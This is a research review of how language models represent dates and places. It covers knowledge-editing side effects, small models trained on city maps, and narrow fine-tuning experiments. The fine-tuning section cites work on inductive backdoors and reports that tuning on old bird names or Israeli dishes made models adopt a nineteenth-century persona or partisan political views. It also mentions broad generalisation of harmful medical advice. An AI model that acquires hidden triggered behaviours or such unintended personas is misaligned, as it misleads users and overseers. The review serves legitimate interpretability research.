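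A high cosine between two facts doesn't guarantee that editing one will disturb the other. In GPT-2 XL, the capitals of Denmark and Sweden had a cosine of 0.88, yet changing Denmark's capital to London altered the log-probability of Stockholm by only 0.07. Baser and colleagues list five more such pairs, but these are weaker evidence because the changes were larger, between 1.03 and 2.12. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the probability of the right answer changed by a factor of about three to eight.

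CLaRE compares whole activations, so even a perfect version of it would not measure a shared time axis. In the toy model, the kind of entity affects the score more than the date does. A late person has the activation (0.5, 1, 0), an early person (−0.5, 1, 0) and a late song (0.5, 0, 1). The cosine is 0.6 between the two people, but only 0.2 between the late person and the late song, which have the same date.

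The most connected facts in the real models are consistent with this. In GPT-J, the top 50 all concern film stars and singers. The first is Kate Winslet's citizenship, which has a cosine above 0.7 with 1,257 other facts. In Llama 3, most of the top facts concern countries. CLaRE may therefore flag side effects most clearly between entities of the same kind, and miss weaker effects that spread from people to songs along a single direction.

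### When similar keys help and when they hurt

Huang and colleagues sorted edits into thirds by how similar the edited fact's key was to those of its neighbours, and compared the five editing methods on GPT-J. Damage to facts that should stay the same rose with similarity. Propagation to facts that should change also rose at first, but could fall again when the keys were very similar.

A short calculation suggests why. Suppose two facts have keys *k₁* and *k₂* and should end up with values *v₁* and *v₂*. The edited matrix must then satisfy

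*W′(k₁ − k₂) = v₁ − v₂*

Similar keys make it easier to edit two facts together if both should get the same new value. If the new values should differ, the edit either mixes up the two facts or requires large weights, which can disturb other facts. For example, if the keys are 0.1 apart and the values are 1 apart, the matrix has to stretch the difference between the keys tenfold.

Dates often create this conflict. If an edit changes Sagan's year of death to 1946, the model should also change its estimate of when his last book could have appeared, though not always to 1946. The facts that most need to change together, each by its own amount, may be the hardest to update with one change to a lookup.

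How tightly the preserved facts' keys clustered together was the best predictor of damage, but tighter clustering was not accompanied by a comparable gain in propagation. These are correlations in naturally occurring facts. The researchers also built an editor that penalises changes to facts whose keys lie close to those of preserved facts. Without the penalty, the editor's relation specificity score in Llama 3 fell from 72.4% to 56.1%. But the penalty also keeps every change small, so removing it does not isolate the effect of key similarity.

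### Edits that fail to cross languages

Editing a fact in one language and checking it in another tests whether a shared representation is enough for an edit to carry over. Sentences with the same meaning in different languages tend to have similar activations in the middle layers, and the correct answer is the same in both languages. If that were enough, an edit in English should also change the answer in Chinese.

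Qin and colleagues tested Baichuan, a model trained mainly on Chinese and English, by editing facts in one language and asking about them in the other. The model rarely gave the new answer, and the gradient similarities were mostly near zero.

Differences in the keys might explain this. A name in the Latin alphabet and the same name in Chinese characters have no tokens in common, and the editors change early or middle layers, where the two may still produce quite different keys. Their representations could become similar only in later layers, too late for the edit to carry over. Qin and colleagues did not measure the keys or check how similar Baichuan's activations were, so Baichuan may instead share its representations of these facts across the two languages less than other models do. Their experiment covered only one model and one pair of languages, but it shows that two questions can have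 the same answer without an edit to one changing the answer to the other.

A similar obstacle should apply to songs and people. "Bohemian Rhapsody" and "Carl Sagan" share no tokens or meaning, so any overlap in their keys must come from something more general.

### Shattered rings

Nishi and colleagues studied how an edit changes the layout of a whole set of entities. They trained a small two-layer model on an artificial world of 2,048 entities arranged in three circular orders. The training text consisted of random walks, such as "entity 1, four steps clockwise in the first order, entity 5". The model learned to name neighbours up to four steps away with 94% to 99% accuracy, and its activations formed rings with the entities in the right order.

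The researchers then used ROME to give an entity a false neighbour. To measure the damage, they recorded the distances between the activations of all pairs of entities in a table *D*, before and after the edit, and computed

*distortion = ‖D(after) − D(before)‖ / ‖D(before)‖*

where the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of all squared entries. They repeated the experiment for false neighbours one to four steps from the true one, and with three other editors, including a MEMIT variant called PMET.

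| Steps between old and new answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, distortion in the edited order | 1.80 | 21.93 | 26.22 | 27.90 |
| ROME, distortion in an order not involved in the edit | 1.84 | 21.89 | 26.52 | 28.68 |
| ROME, accuracy change in that uninvolved order, in points | −1.8 | −67.0 | −76.1 | −77.9 |
| MEMIT, distortion in the edited order | 1.89 | 8.58 | 9.32 | 8.78 |
| PMET, distortion in the edited order | 1.83 | 6.55 | 6.44 | 6.41 |

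Nishi and colleagues call the effect representation shattering, and conclude that it grows with the distance between the old and the new fact. This holds for ROME, but with the other editors, distortion grows almost entirely between one step and two, then levels off. The longest edits moved a fact only four steps around a ring of 2,048, so the experiment doesn't test long moves.

The edit damaged the uninvolved order as much as the order containing the edited fact. If damage spread along a shared structure, as the shared-axis forecast assumes, the edited order should have been damaged most. The three orders contain the same entities and share the same small set of weights, which was evidently enough to spread the damage. An edit's distance may therefore predict how much damage it does, but not which facts it damages.

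The distortion measure would also miss a uniform shift, which is what the simplest forecast predicts. If an edit moved every song, person and headline ten years earlier along a shared axis, the distances between them would stay the same and the distortion would be zero. The measure does detect stretching, mixing and collapse.

Nishi and colleagues found a similar pattern in pretrained models. Llama 3 arranges the months in a ring, and they used MEMIT to make 36 false edits about which month comes eight, nine or ten months after another. The false answers were one, two or three months too early. Larger errors distorted the ring more and further reduced the model's accuracy on a general test of knowledge and reasoning. They also saw the ring break up in Mamba, which has a different architecture.

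Their experiment with places comes closest to an edit along a geographical axis. They used ROME on GPT-2 XL to change the country of Paris to Spain in one copy of the model and to the United Kingdom in another, then compared the activations for 25 cities and five countries. Both edits pulled the activations for the whole set closer together. The United Kingdom was further from France than Spain was in the model's layout, and moving Paris there distorted the layout more. Across edits to all 25 cities, moving a city to the farthest country caused on average 1.15 times as much distortion as moving it to the closest.

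So editing a fact about one city can disturb the representations of other cities and of countries. But the result is only about distances between activations. It doesn't show whether the model changed its answers about Lyon or Madrid, or whether the other cities' representations moved towards the edited city's new country, as they might if the model used a shared place axis.

### An edit that would test a shared axis

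None of these studies changes a person's date and then checks whether the model's dates for songs change too. Testing this would require a model in which a probe fitted on people's dates also predicts the dates of songs. The researcher would change one person's year of death at a time, making it 50 years earlier in one copy of the model and 50 years later in another. After each edit, the researcher would record the probability the model gives to every plausible year for several hundred songs, headlines and other people, since a small effect may leave the most likely year unchanged.

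The average shift could be misleading because, under ROME, songs with positive and negative key overlaps move in opposite directions. Their shifts could cancel out even if people and songs fully shared an axis and a readout. A better test would plot each song's shift against its key overlap, after whitening the keys with *C*.

If an edit moves Sagan 50 years earlier and songs use the same readout, the points should lie near a line through zero with a slope of 50 years. The slope should be 25 years if the readout for songs responds half as strongly, and zero if it does not respond to the direction of the edit. Steering the songs' activations along *δ* before any edit would show which slope to expect. This step could follow Heinzerling and Inui's birth-year experiments.

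Several comparisons would help to rule out other causes:

- An equally large edit to an undated fact about the same person, such as citizenship, should disturb the same songs without shifting their dates consistently.
- Questions about undated facts, such as who wrote a song, would show whether the edit affects dates in particular.
- Edits to several different target years would reveal copying, because the extra probability would follow the exact year of the edit.
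- Comparing songs with equal key overlap but different dates would show whether the edit moves the whole axis or only the part near the edited year.

A version for places could edit a model to put the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris, a standard example in the editing literature. Rome lies about 7 degrees south and 10 degrees east of Paris. If landmarks and cities share both axes and their readouts, then the model's location for a city whose key overlaps the tower's by 0.1 should shift about 0.7 degrees south and 1 degree east. A random disturbance would be unlikely to produce both shifts in that proportion across many cities.

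## Controlled pretraining: models trained on a known map

Editing experiments use pretrained language models, whose training text is too large for anyone to check. If an edit to a person does not generalize to the songs, the cause could be the model's axes, the text it learned from, or the editing method. A researcher who trains a small model from scratch can change one of these at a time.

### A world of city codes

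Park built a world from the coordinates of 5,075 real cities, each with more than 100,000 inhabitants. Every city has a random code, and the training text consists of geometric questions and their answers. For example, "dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769" gives the distance between two cities on a flat map, in tenths of a degree. The other six tasks cover the angle formed by three cities, the area of a triangle, the perimeter of a polygon, the compass direction from one city to another, whether a city lies inside a ring of others, and whether two line segments cross.

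The text never gives a city's coordinates, and the random codes contain no clue to them. If a probe can recover latitude and longitude from the activations, the model has derived them from the answers. Park also knows the correct answer to every question about a newly added city, because the city's coordinates determine the answers in all seven tasks.

The models have six layers and only 128 numbers per activation. Those trained on a single task arranged the cities in ways that depended on the task: distance gave long threads, angle a flat sheet, and compass direction separate clusters. To compare the arrangements, Park used a measure of representational similarity called CKA. For each model, it takes a table of the inner products between the activations of every pair of cities, after subtracting averages. The CKA of two models is the cosine between their tables *K* and *L*:

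*CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ · ‖L‖)*

A score of 1 means that the two arrangements are the same apart from rotation and overall size.

Excluding the crossing task, which models did not learn when trained on it alone, models trained on different single tasks had scores as low as 0.48 with each other. Models trained on two tasks scored above 0.84 with each other, even when they had no task in common. In a model trained on all seven tasks, the main directions of variation already showed a recognisable map of the world. Training on more kinds of question seems to lead models towards the same map, which makes shared axes more plausible in large language models, whose training text is far more varied.

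### Teaching the model about Atlantis

Park then fine-tuned the seven-task model to add Atlantis, a set of 100 invented cities in the middle of the Atlantic. The data contained 100,000 questions from a single task, each involving at least one Atlantis city. Park mixed in 20,000 old questions to limit forgetting, and a few hundred questions without Atlantis cities from each task to keep all seven in use. If the model puts the new cities on its map, it should also be able to answer the other six kinds of question about them.

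After training on angles, the model could make considerable use of Atlantis in every task, but after training on distances, it could use Atlantis only for distances. A lack of information probably doesn't explain this difference, since the distances to three known cities that are not in a line fix a point on a flat map, and each Atlantis city appeared in at least 1,000 questions on average.

CKA scores from the single-task models partly predicted these results. If a model trained only on angles and another trained only on perimeters had arranged the cities similarly, teaching Atlantis through angles tended to help with perimeters. This is puzzling because the scores come from other models, while the fine-tuned model had learned all seven tasks together and seemed to have one map for all of them. Distance was the task least similar to the others, which Park calls a divergent task.

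When the fine-tuning data combined two tasks, including the distance task hurt performance. A model trained on two tasks would be expected to do at least as well as the better of the two single-task models. Of the 21 possible pairs, all those that fell clearly short of this included distance.

To find the reason, Park fitted a coordinate probe to the activations for 4,000 ordinary cities and applied it to Atlantis. After fine-tuning on data without distance, the probe put the Atlantis cities fairly close to their true positions. When the data included distance, its errors were nearly ten times larger, and the new cities lay off the map. A model that had Atlantis in its pretraining data located it as accurately as any other place, so its position in the ocean was not the problem. A model with about four times as many parameters also generalized worse when the data included distance.

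So a model can use one map to answer questions even when training fails to add new cities to that map. This is the same difference between the forward and backward passes described earlier, but in a network that learned the map on its own. Park hypothesizes that gradient descent on the distance task stores the new cities in directions that the other tasks do not use.

Park cautions that the link with CKA is correlational, and that making a task's representation more similar to the others might not improve generalization. Only one task diverged, so something else about the distance task could explain the harm. CKA also ignores overall scale, which determined how far a correction spread in the earlier example of the song and the person.

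The Atlantis experiment uses different questions about the same new cities. A similar experiment for time would teach a model the year Sagan died, then test whether it can answer if Sagan outlived Popper. Testing whether a shift in the model's dates for people also shifts its dates for songs is a separate experiment that needs two groups of entities.

### The same data, 278 models

In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) divided nearly the same world into two groups, the Americas and everywhere else. They pretrained 278 models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. The pretraining questions mixed the two groups freely. Half of the examples also introduced temporary cities with written coordinates, so these models saw coordinates, but never those of the permanent cities.

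Each model then learned to compute the signed angle between two line segments, each joining a pair of cities. In the fine-tuning data, all four cities in a question came from the same group. The test questions combined cities from both groups, so a model needed to place both groups on a common map to do well. An answer counted as correct if it was within 10 degrees of the true angle.

The final pretraining losses were within a 5% band, but the test scores ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. A model that always gave the most common angle would score 0.10. Yang and Park count a model as generalizing across groups if it scores above 0.205, and as good if it reaches 0.30. Only 62 of the 278 models generalized, and 15 were good. The median score within a group was 0.89, so most models learned the task but could not apply it across groups, even though they had seen the groups mixed throughout pretraining.

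Random variation in fine-tuning explains little of this. When Yang and Park fine-tuned 43 randomly chosen models ten times each, the pretraining seed accounted for about 74% of the variation in scores. They also recombined the starting weights and data orders of ten models and found that neither alone made a model score well, so reusing a good model's starting weights would not reliably produce another good model.

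### Supplying or copying a map

To test whether the map causes the difference, Yang and Park changed it directly. In a separate version of the setup, they added a vector computed from each city's true coordinates to its activations throughout pretraining and fine-tuning. The average score across groups rose from 0.17 to 0.90. When they shuffled the coordinates, so that each city had a consistent but wrong position, the score stayed at 0.17. The gain therefore comes from correct geometry, not just from giving each city a unique label. But the models came to depend on the supplied coordinates and scored no better than chance without them at test time. The 0.90 is what a model can score when given a perfect map, and no model scored that high with a map it had learned itself.

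Their second method, representation distillation, copies the map of a good model (the teacher) into a weak one. During further training on ordinary pretraining text, a penalty pulls the weak model's activations after the fifth layer towards the teacher's:

*penalty = ‖h(weak) − h(teacher)‖²*

The penalty stays on during fine-tuning. With it, two weak models scored 0.28 and 0.27, up from 0.10 and 0.08 after ordinary fine-tuning. For comparison, Yang and Park trained the same two models to imitate the teacher's next-token probabilities. The models then agreed with the teacher slightly more often than before, but both scored 0.07.

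Two models can therefore give nearly the same answers and still respond very differently to further training. Testing a model's answers about songs and people would not show whether changing its answers about one would also change its answers about the other.

The copied map did not persist well without the penalty. When Yang and Park removed the penalty before fine-tuning, one of the weak models rose to 0.20 and then fell to 0.13, and the other reached only 0.10. Much of the gain depends on the teacher's continued influence, which suggests that ordinary fine-tuning degrades a map even when the new task does not require moving any city.

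### Two groups that never met

In another version, no pretraining question involved cities from both groups. The models learned a separate map for each group, and none of 30 fine-tuning runs scored above 0.20 across groups. Yang and Park then trained such models on all seven original tasks, using questions that combined the groups. The two maps spread into each other but did not form a single map. None of the 25 runs that followed passed the 0.205 mark, and the example they report scored 0.11. Distillation from a teacher with a joint map raised one of the separated models from 0.08 to 0.32.

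This is the closest analogue so far to two entity types without a common axis. Both groups of cities had the same kinds of question and the same number format, just as people and songs both have years. The models still did not align the two groups, and later training on the connections between them did not fix this. If a language model finished pretraining with separate timelines for people and songs, fine-tuning on texts that mention both might not join the timelines either.

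But the separation was more extreme than anything in ordinary text, where people and songs of the same decade appear near the same words. Karkada and colleagues described this mechanism for timelines. Years are also absolute, whereas the city tasks depend only on relative positions. If all cities in the Americas shifted sideways together, every answer about the Americas alone would stay the same, so the data barely determine where one map lies relative to the other. A language model has to produce the same tokens, "1975", for a song and for a death in that year, which favors aligning the two timelines.

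### What a probe could have predicted

The results most useful for forecasting come from ten summaries that Yang and Park computed for each pretrained model before fine-tuning. One summary, the city version of holding out an entity type, measured how well a coordinate probe fitted on one group of cities worked on the other. Among the 278 models, this score and the other summaries of the map's geometry barely predicted generalization.

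A different probe did better. Yang and Park fitted it to predict the answer to the new task, the angle itself, from the activation at the equals sign before the model was trained on that task. They fitted it only on questions within a group.

| Measured before fine-tuning | Correlation with generalization | Share of good models in the best tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0 | 5.4% |
| Summaries of the map's geometry | At most 0.16 in size | 8–12% |
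| Pretraining loss | −0.41 | 7% |
| Probe for the answer | 0.32 | 26% |

The 27 models with the best answer probe included 7 of the 15 good ones, where a random choice would include one or two. This selection still missed 8 good models and included 20 that were not good. With so few good models, the probe's advantage over pretraining loss could be due to chance. The 95% interval for the difference between their shares of good models runs from −4 to 41 percentage points.

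For the shared-axis forecasts, this suggests that probing for where songs and people fall on a timeline is less informative than probing for the particular answer that training will change. A model may encode a date in a form that a probe can find but is of little use for the new task.

A short trial of the training itself was more informative. Ordinary fine-tuning lets weak models fit the task by reshaping their maps, so high accuracy on familiar questions is weak evidence that a model will generalize. When Yang and Park penalised changes to the fifth-layer activations, the weak models could no longer do this, and accuracy within groups ranged from 0.10 to 0.86. Ranking the models by that accuracy placed a model that generalizes above one that does not 95% of the time (an AUC of 0.95). The trial doesn't require questions that combine the groups, so a developer could run a version on songs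 alone before asking about people.

### A replication in language models

Yang and Park repeated the distillation experiment with Pythia, a family of open language models. Pythia has ten public pretraining runs with different seeds at each of two sizes, 160 million and 410 million parameters. The fine-tuning text described 400 invented people, each living in one of 60 cities in 20 countries. It stated every person's city and every city's country. For 240 of the people, it also included a question about which country they live in, and the test used the same question for the other 160.

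After ordinary fine-tuning, the smaller models answered between 21% and 32% of the test questions correctly, and the larger ones between 30% and 54%. Yang and Park then added a penalty that trained a model to match the activations of a stronger one, the teacher. In the worst of the smaller models, applying it at the tenth of 12 layers raised the score from 0.22 to 0.40. A control that used the model's own earlier activations as the target reached 0.26. For the larger size, they tried 24 combinations of teacher, recipient, penalty strength and layer, using two late layers. In 22 of them, every run with a teacher beat every control run. Matching early layers did not improve the score, and imitating the teacher's outputs left it close to that of ordinary fine-tuning.

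The replication shows that, in models trained on real text, activations can carry an ability to generalize that outputs do not carry. The task tests whether a model can combine two facts. It does not involve a map or an axis, since the countries have no order, and the copied activations might help for reasons unrelated to geometry.

### Fractured representations

Models that appear to have a unified representation may rarely have one. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary training tends to produce fractured, entangled representations. A representation is fractured if the network has several separate mechanisms for one thing, and entangled if mechanisms for independent things interfere with each other. For example, a model with one timeline for people and another for songs would have a fractured representation of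 time.

Kumar and colleagues' main example is a picture of a skull. A small network takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour, so the picture shows everything the network does. The original came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. Kumar and colleagues trained a second network with the same layout to draw the same skull, using gradient descent. The two pictures look identical. Left-right symmetry appears in the early layers of the Picbreeder network, but only at the output of the trained one. Changing a single weight in the Picbreeder network can open the mouth and leave the rest intact, while changing one in the trained network distorts the picture. The difference remained when they varied the weights in random directions, so it does not depend on changing one weight at a time.

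These experiments change weights, so they are more relevant to fine-tuning than probes are. Kumar and colleagues have less evidence for language models, and it comes from old systems. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese, whereas GPT-4 could do both. They concede that more data may have unified the model's arithmetic or only filled the gaps, and that one cannot tell which from behaviour alone. They also concede that a network trained on many skulls might discover symmetry, and that the architecture of language models may already help.

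A later paper, Lehman and Stanley's *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), tests whether a unified representation reduces forgetting during further training. It compares a network built by hand for the function *y = |x|*, which is symmetric around zero, with networks that had learned the function from data. Lehman and Stanley trained each network only on positive *x*, first towards a slope of 0.25 and then back to 1, and repeated this 20 times. Afterwards the hand-built network was much more accurate for negative *x* than the others, but only if the slope had changed in small steps. When the new target was a sawtooth, which has no such symmetry, the hand-built network forgot more than the others.

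The Picbreeder networks also forgot less than trained ones when the change suited their structure, such as a skull opening its mouth. When Lehman and Stanley painted an X on one side of the skull instead, every network forgot a lot. Adding spare neurons to the Picbreeder networks made forgetting worse, apparently because training used the new neurons to fit the change locally.

A shared axis might behave similarly. The effect of training that dates all 1950s songs slightly earlier could spread along the axis, while a large or irregular correction might break it. But Lehman and Stanley measured accuracy after the function returned to its original form. A network whose negative half never changed would also score well, so the result is better evidence that unified networks preserve what they have learned than that changes spread through them.

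Researchers who study individual neurons offer the nearest thing to a reply. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons in large models are understandable, and that researchers misread the classic evidence that neurons mix concepts arbitrarily. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) support this with technical results in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, describing neurons as sparse and predictable. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) qualifies the sparsity claim by measuring how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number, and the largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest.

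If Cammarata is right, large models are less entangled than Kumar and colleagues fear, but they could still be fractured. One neuron might respond only to the decade of a song and another only to the decade of a person. Both would be easy to understand, but changing one would not affect the other. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) make a related objection to Cammarata, arguing that describing a representation is different from judging whether it is good. They propose a training penalty that favours regular activation patterns. With this penalty, a small transformer generalized on a division problem in less than a tenth as many steps, but the experiment does not test how later changes spread.

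### What carries over to large models

Large models differ from the city models in ways that favour sharing. They learn from many more kinds of text, and Park found that even a second task made maps much more alike. Fine-tuning also seems to reuse the functions that neurons acquired in pretraining, as *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found in open-weight language models. A change made by fine-tuning could therefore spread to any entity type that uses the same neurons.

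A model's failure to update a map it already has is harder to dismiss as a feature of small models. Park's seven-task model had a clear map of the world, but training on distances did not add Atlantis to it. More varied pretraining might produce better maps without making gradient descent use them. These small models cannot show how common such failures are at scale, but they show that a model with a good probe score can still fail this way.

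The seed results also limit how far a finding about one model applies to another. Among the larger Pythia models, which differ only in seed, scores after the same fine-tuning ranged from 0.30 to 0.54. A forecast tested on one model would need a new test on its successor, even if the developer changed only the seed.

These city experiments add new cities or a new task, but none changes the locations of cities the model already knows, which is what the shared-axis forecasts are about. A researcher could test this in the city world by computing distances within the Americas from a map stretched by 10%, fine-tuning a model on them, and checking whether the distances it gives within Europe and Asia also grow by 10%. Repeating the test on models with joint maps and models with separate maps would show how much of the spread depends on the shared map, and how much would happen anyway because all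 distance questions use the same readout.

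## Fine-tuning evidence: narrow training about one period or place

Under the shared-axis forecast, a model fine-tuned only on songs from the 1950s should also date people and headlines earlier. In the closest experiments, large language models are trained on data from a single period or place and then tested on unrelated subjects. Several experiments find a wide shift, but mostly in the time or country from which the model answers, which is a different property from the dates it gives for people and songs.

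### Old bird names

Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025), in *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 208 examples. In each, the user asks for a bird species and the model answers with a name used in the nineteenth century but not today. They trained on the data three times, using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them.

After fine-tuning, the model behaved as if it were in the nineteenth century, even on questions unrelated to birds. It cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention and gave the number of US states as 38. Betley and colleagues repeated some of their experiments on open models, so this kind of spread is not limited to GPT-4.1.

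Training on modern bird names also produced some nineteenth-century answers, so part of the effect doesn't depend on the age of the names. The difference between the models trained on old and modern names is a fair measure of what the old names contribute. The reasons for the modern-name result remain unclear, but the format may be partly responsible, since a long list of bare species names looks more like an old catalogue than a modern chat.

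### What a shift along a time axis would look like

A time axis offers a simple explanation. All 208 examples use the same question, so the keys that enter each weight matrix at the end of the question are nearly identical. Training can then act almost like the constant offset described in the theory section, pushing the activation for any prompt with a similar key in the same direction, which could be toward the past on the time axis.

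The two published answers don't fit a single position on such an axis well, because the United States had 38 states from 1876 to 1889, when the telegraph was already several decades old. Two answers are too few to settle this, but a researcher could ask a hundred questions whose answers each imply a date and check how well the dates agree.

A bigger difficulty is that the year a model answers as if it were living in differs from the date of a person or song. Suppose training shifts dates on a shared time axis back by a century. Carl Sagan's death would move from 1996 to 1896, and Dante's from 1321 to 1221. A model that answers like someone living in 1880 should still date Dante's death to 1321 and have no answer for Sagan. Asking the bird model when Dante died would therefore distinguish these explanations better than asking about states or inventions.

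### Inferring a speaker

Betley and colleagues explain the result by the kind of speaker that the training data imply. They compare three ways the model could behave after training: as a modern assistant, as an assistant from the nineteenth century, or as an assistant that belongs to the nineteenth century only when someone asks about birds. In Bayesian terms, the support for each behaviour is

*support after training ∝ prior × likelihood of the training data*

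If each old bird name is ten times more likely to come from a nineteenth-century speaker than from a modern one, 208 independent examples together are 10²⁰⁸ times more likely, which rules out the modern assistant. But an assistant that speaks from the nineteenth century only about birds would give the same training answers as one that always does, so the data cannot be used to distinguish them, and which one the model learns depends on the prior.

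Betley and colleagues suggest that acting as if it were the nineteenth century in general is simpler for the model than doing so only when naming birds. Its pretraining text contains many nineteenth-century speakers, but presumably none who sound that way only when naming birds. A short LoRA run on 208 examples also probably keeps the model close to the representations it already has. As indirect support, they cite work by Turner and colleagues on harmful medical advice, in which fitting the training data equally well took larger weight changes when the bad behaviour was narrow than when it was broad. The same comparison could be made with the bird data.

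This account is more compatible with answers that imply different decades, because Betley and colleagues do not assume one coherent character. The persona could be a mixture of behaviours that share only the century. That flexibility makes the account harder to refute. It also does not explain the result for modern bird names, which a nineteenth-century speaker is no more likely to use than a modern one. Betley and colleagues describe their explanation as post hoc and offer no general theory for predicting how a model will generalize from a new dataset.

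The model might also infer a type of document, such as an old book of natural history, without taking on any character. A model can make this general kind of inference without training. In *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026) put biographical facts about one person into the prompt of Llama 3.3 70B, and after five to ten facts the model began to identify as that person. The weights stayed the same, so gradient updates could not have spread the change from one subject to another, though fine-tuning may still work differently.

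One reader of Betley and colleagues' post suggested that training strengthens existing circuits, such as one for acting like a nineteenth-century person, because that is an easy way to make the old names more probable. This is compatible with the model inferring a speaker or a document, and also with a time axis, which could be one of the things that training strengthens.

The bird data cannot distinguish between these accounts because an old bird name both comes from the past and indicates who is writing. Training data whose writer and subject come from different periods could distinguish them. If a model learns to answer questions about 1850s inventions in a modern historian's voice, a shift along a time axis should still move unrelated answers towards the past, while inference about the speaker should leave them in the present. If it is trained on nineteenth-century essays about ancient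 Rome, the axis account predicts a shift towards antiquity, and the speaker account predicts a shift towards the nineteenth century.

### German city names and Israeli dishes

Betley and colleagues also trained a model to use the German names of former German cities now in Poland or Czechia. The model then behaved as if it were in Germany between the 1920s and the 1940s. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) describes a variant in which the training data only pair numbers with cities, such as 91 with Danzig. The data contain no nationalist text, yet the tuned model brings up German nationalism and the imperial and Nazi eras without being asked.

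An axis for latitude or longitude cannot explain this, because Danzig and Gdańsk are the same city. The two names differ in who uses them and when. A shift in time alone does not explain it either, because the model also shifted toward one particular country.

In the food experiment, the model learned to name only Israeli dishes when asked for a dish. It then gave partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions. Betley and colleagues compared sparse autoencoder features before and after training. Features related to Israel in general had become more active, but features for Israeli food had not. Training seems to have changed something broader than the task required, which is consistent with the model's political answers.

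The model's behaviour is more informative than this internal evidence about whether the broader change is a movement along a place axis, since an autoencoder can split an axis into separate features. Israel lies next to Lebanon and Jordan, so a shift in latitude and longitude should make the model favour those countries almost as much, and would not explain why it takes Israel's side in a political dispute. A yes/no feature for the country, or an inference about the speaker, fits better. A researcher could test this by asking the tuned model to name singers, rivers and towns. A place axis should also make answers from neighbouring countries more common, with the effect fading gradually with distance, whereas a country feature should affect only answers from Israel.

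Fine-tuning can also shift a model's political views when geography plays no part. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026) found that training on 200 dry economics questions with left- or right-leaning answers shifted a model's views on subjects far from economics. Data on musical preferences, such as liking country music, had a similar effect. Musical taste is not a location, so the connection must come from what else people with that taste tend to say, or from what writers tend to mention alongside it. The result for Israeli dishes could arise in the same way.

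### Training a model to answer as of a given year

In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) deliberately shifted a model's assumed present, which the bird data shift by accident. They built 20,148 questions from Wikipedia tables, and each question had at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on the answers that were correct in one chosen year, without mentioning any year in the questions, and tested it on other questions. The 5,000 training questions were ones the model could sometimes answer correctly when the prompt named the year, because the aim was to make it give a different one of the facts it had already learned.

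The table gives the results for the 70-billion-parameter model. The F1 score measures word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, and a perfect match scores 100.

| Model | Score on 2021 answers | Score on 2022 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 19.8 | 17.2 |
| Fine-tuned on 2021 answers | 29.2 | 20.8 |
| Fine-tuned on 2022 answers | 23.7 | 27.9 |

Each model did best on the year of its own training data, so training did more than make it prefer newer facts. The score for matching the correct answer of any year hardly changed, from 55.9 to 56.7 or 55.4. The model had about as many facts available as before, but it drew more of them from the chosen year. Zhao and colleagues also moved the model back to 2010, which multiplied its score on that year's answers by 2.8.

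The controls are unusually relevant to whether the model has a shared axis. The training and test questions came from different Wikipedia pages, and the gain did not grow with the similarity between a test question and the training questions, as it would have if the effect had spread through similar wording or subjects. Training on answers from random years did not bring the model up to date, so practice with the question format does not explain the gain. Developers can evidently also shift a model's assumed date without meaning to. In another control, training on NaturalQuestions, a standard set of questions and answers, pulled the model towards 2017, perhaps because much of the dataset's information dates from around then.

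These results suggest that answers to questions on many subjects depend on a common setting for the year. This setting is unlikely to be the time axis that probes find for people, because the axis Barenholtz measured was far too coarse to separate 2021 from 2022. The answers here are also mostly names rather than dates, so a model could learn to pick the latest champion or office-holder it has seen without changing the date it assigns to any event.

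### When one present moves and another does not

A model may have more than one setting even for the current year. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* measures that year in two ways. The stated year is the one a model gives when a prompt asks for it. The tense year is the first year after which the model gives "is", "are" or "will" a higher probability than "was" or "were" in prompts of the form "In 1960 there". In OLMo2-1B, a small open model, both are close to 2023 after ordinary fine-tuning.

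The researchers then added a constant to every number from 1000 to 9999 in the fine-tuning data, once for each of eight target years.

| Target year | Stated year | Tense year |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988 | 2020 |
| 2005 | 2005 | 2020 |
| 2008 | 2008 | 2020 |
| 2017 | 2017 | 2020 |
| 2029 | 2030 | 2029 |
| 2041 | 2041 | 2040 |
| 2058 | 2058 | 2050 |
| 2223 | 2223 | 2022 |

The stated year was always within a year of the target, but the tense year matched the target only once and never moved further back than 2020. The broader pattern of tenses weakens the evidence that the tense year moves more easily towards the future. The study also uses cross-entropy to score how well the tenses match the target across the years from 1900 to 2250, with lower scores being better. A model that always gave past and future equal probability would score 0.69 with natural logarithms. The models for 2029, 2041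 and 2058 scored 0.81, 1.24 and 1.52, so their tenses fitted the new dates worse than equal probabilities would.

Targeted changes to the stated year or the tense year also failed to carry over fully to the other. Editing with MEMIT brought the tense year within six years of all eight targets but left the stated year at 2022 or 2023. Editing with ROME set the stated year to every target exactly but left the tense year between 2020 and 2023. In a model fine-tuned to use system prompts that name a target year, such a prompt changed the stated year in 94.6% of 351 cases and the tense year in 1.7%. The gap persisted in larger and newer models. Qwen3.5-27B stated the prompted year every time, but its tense year matched in only 53.3% of cases.

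The study attributes the difference to when in training each is learned. The tense year comes from pretraining, where years and verb forms occur together, while a model acquires a stable stated year only in fine-tuning. An association learned earlier and from so much text may be harder to shift. The bird model's changed answer about the number of states therefore does not show that everything it associates with the present has shifted.

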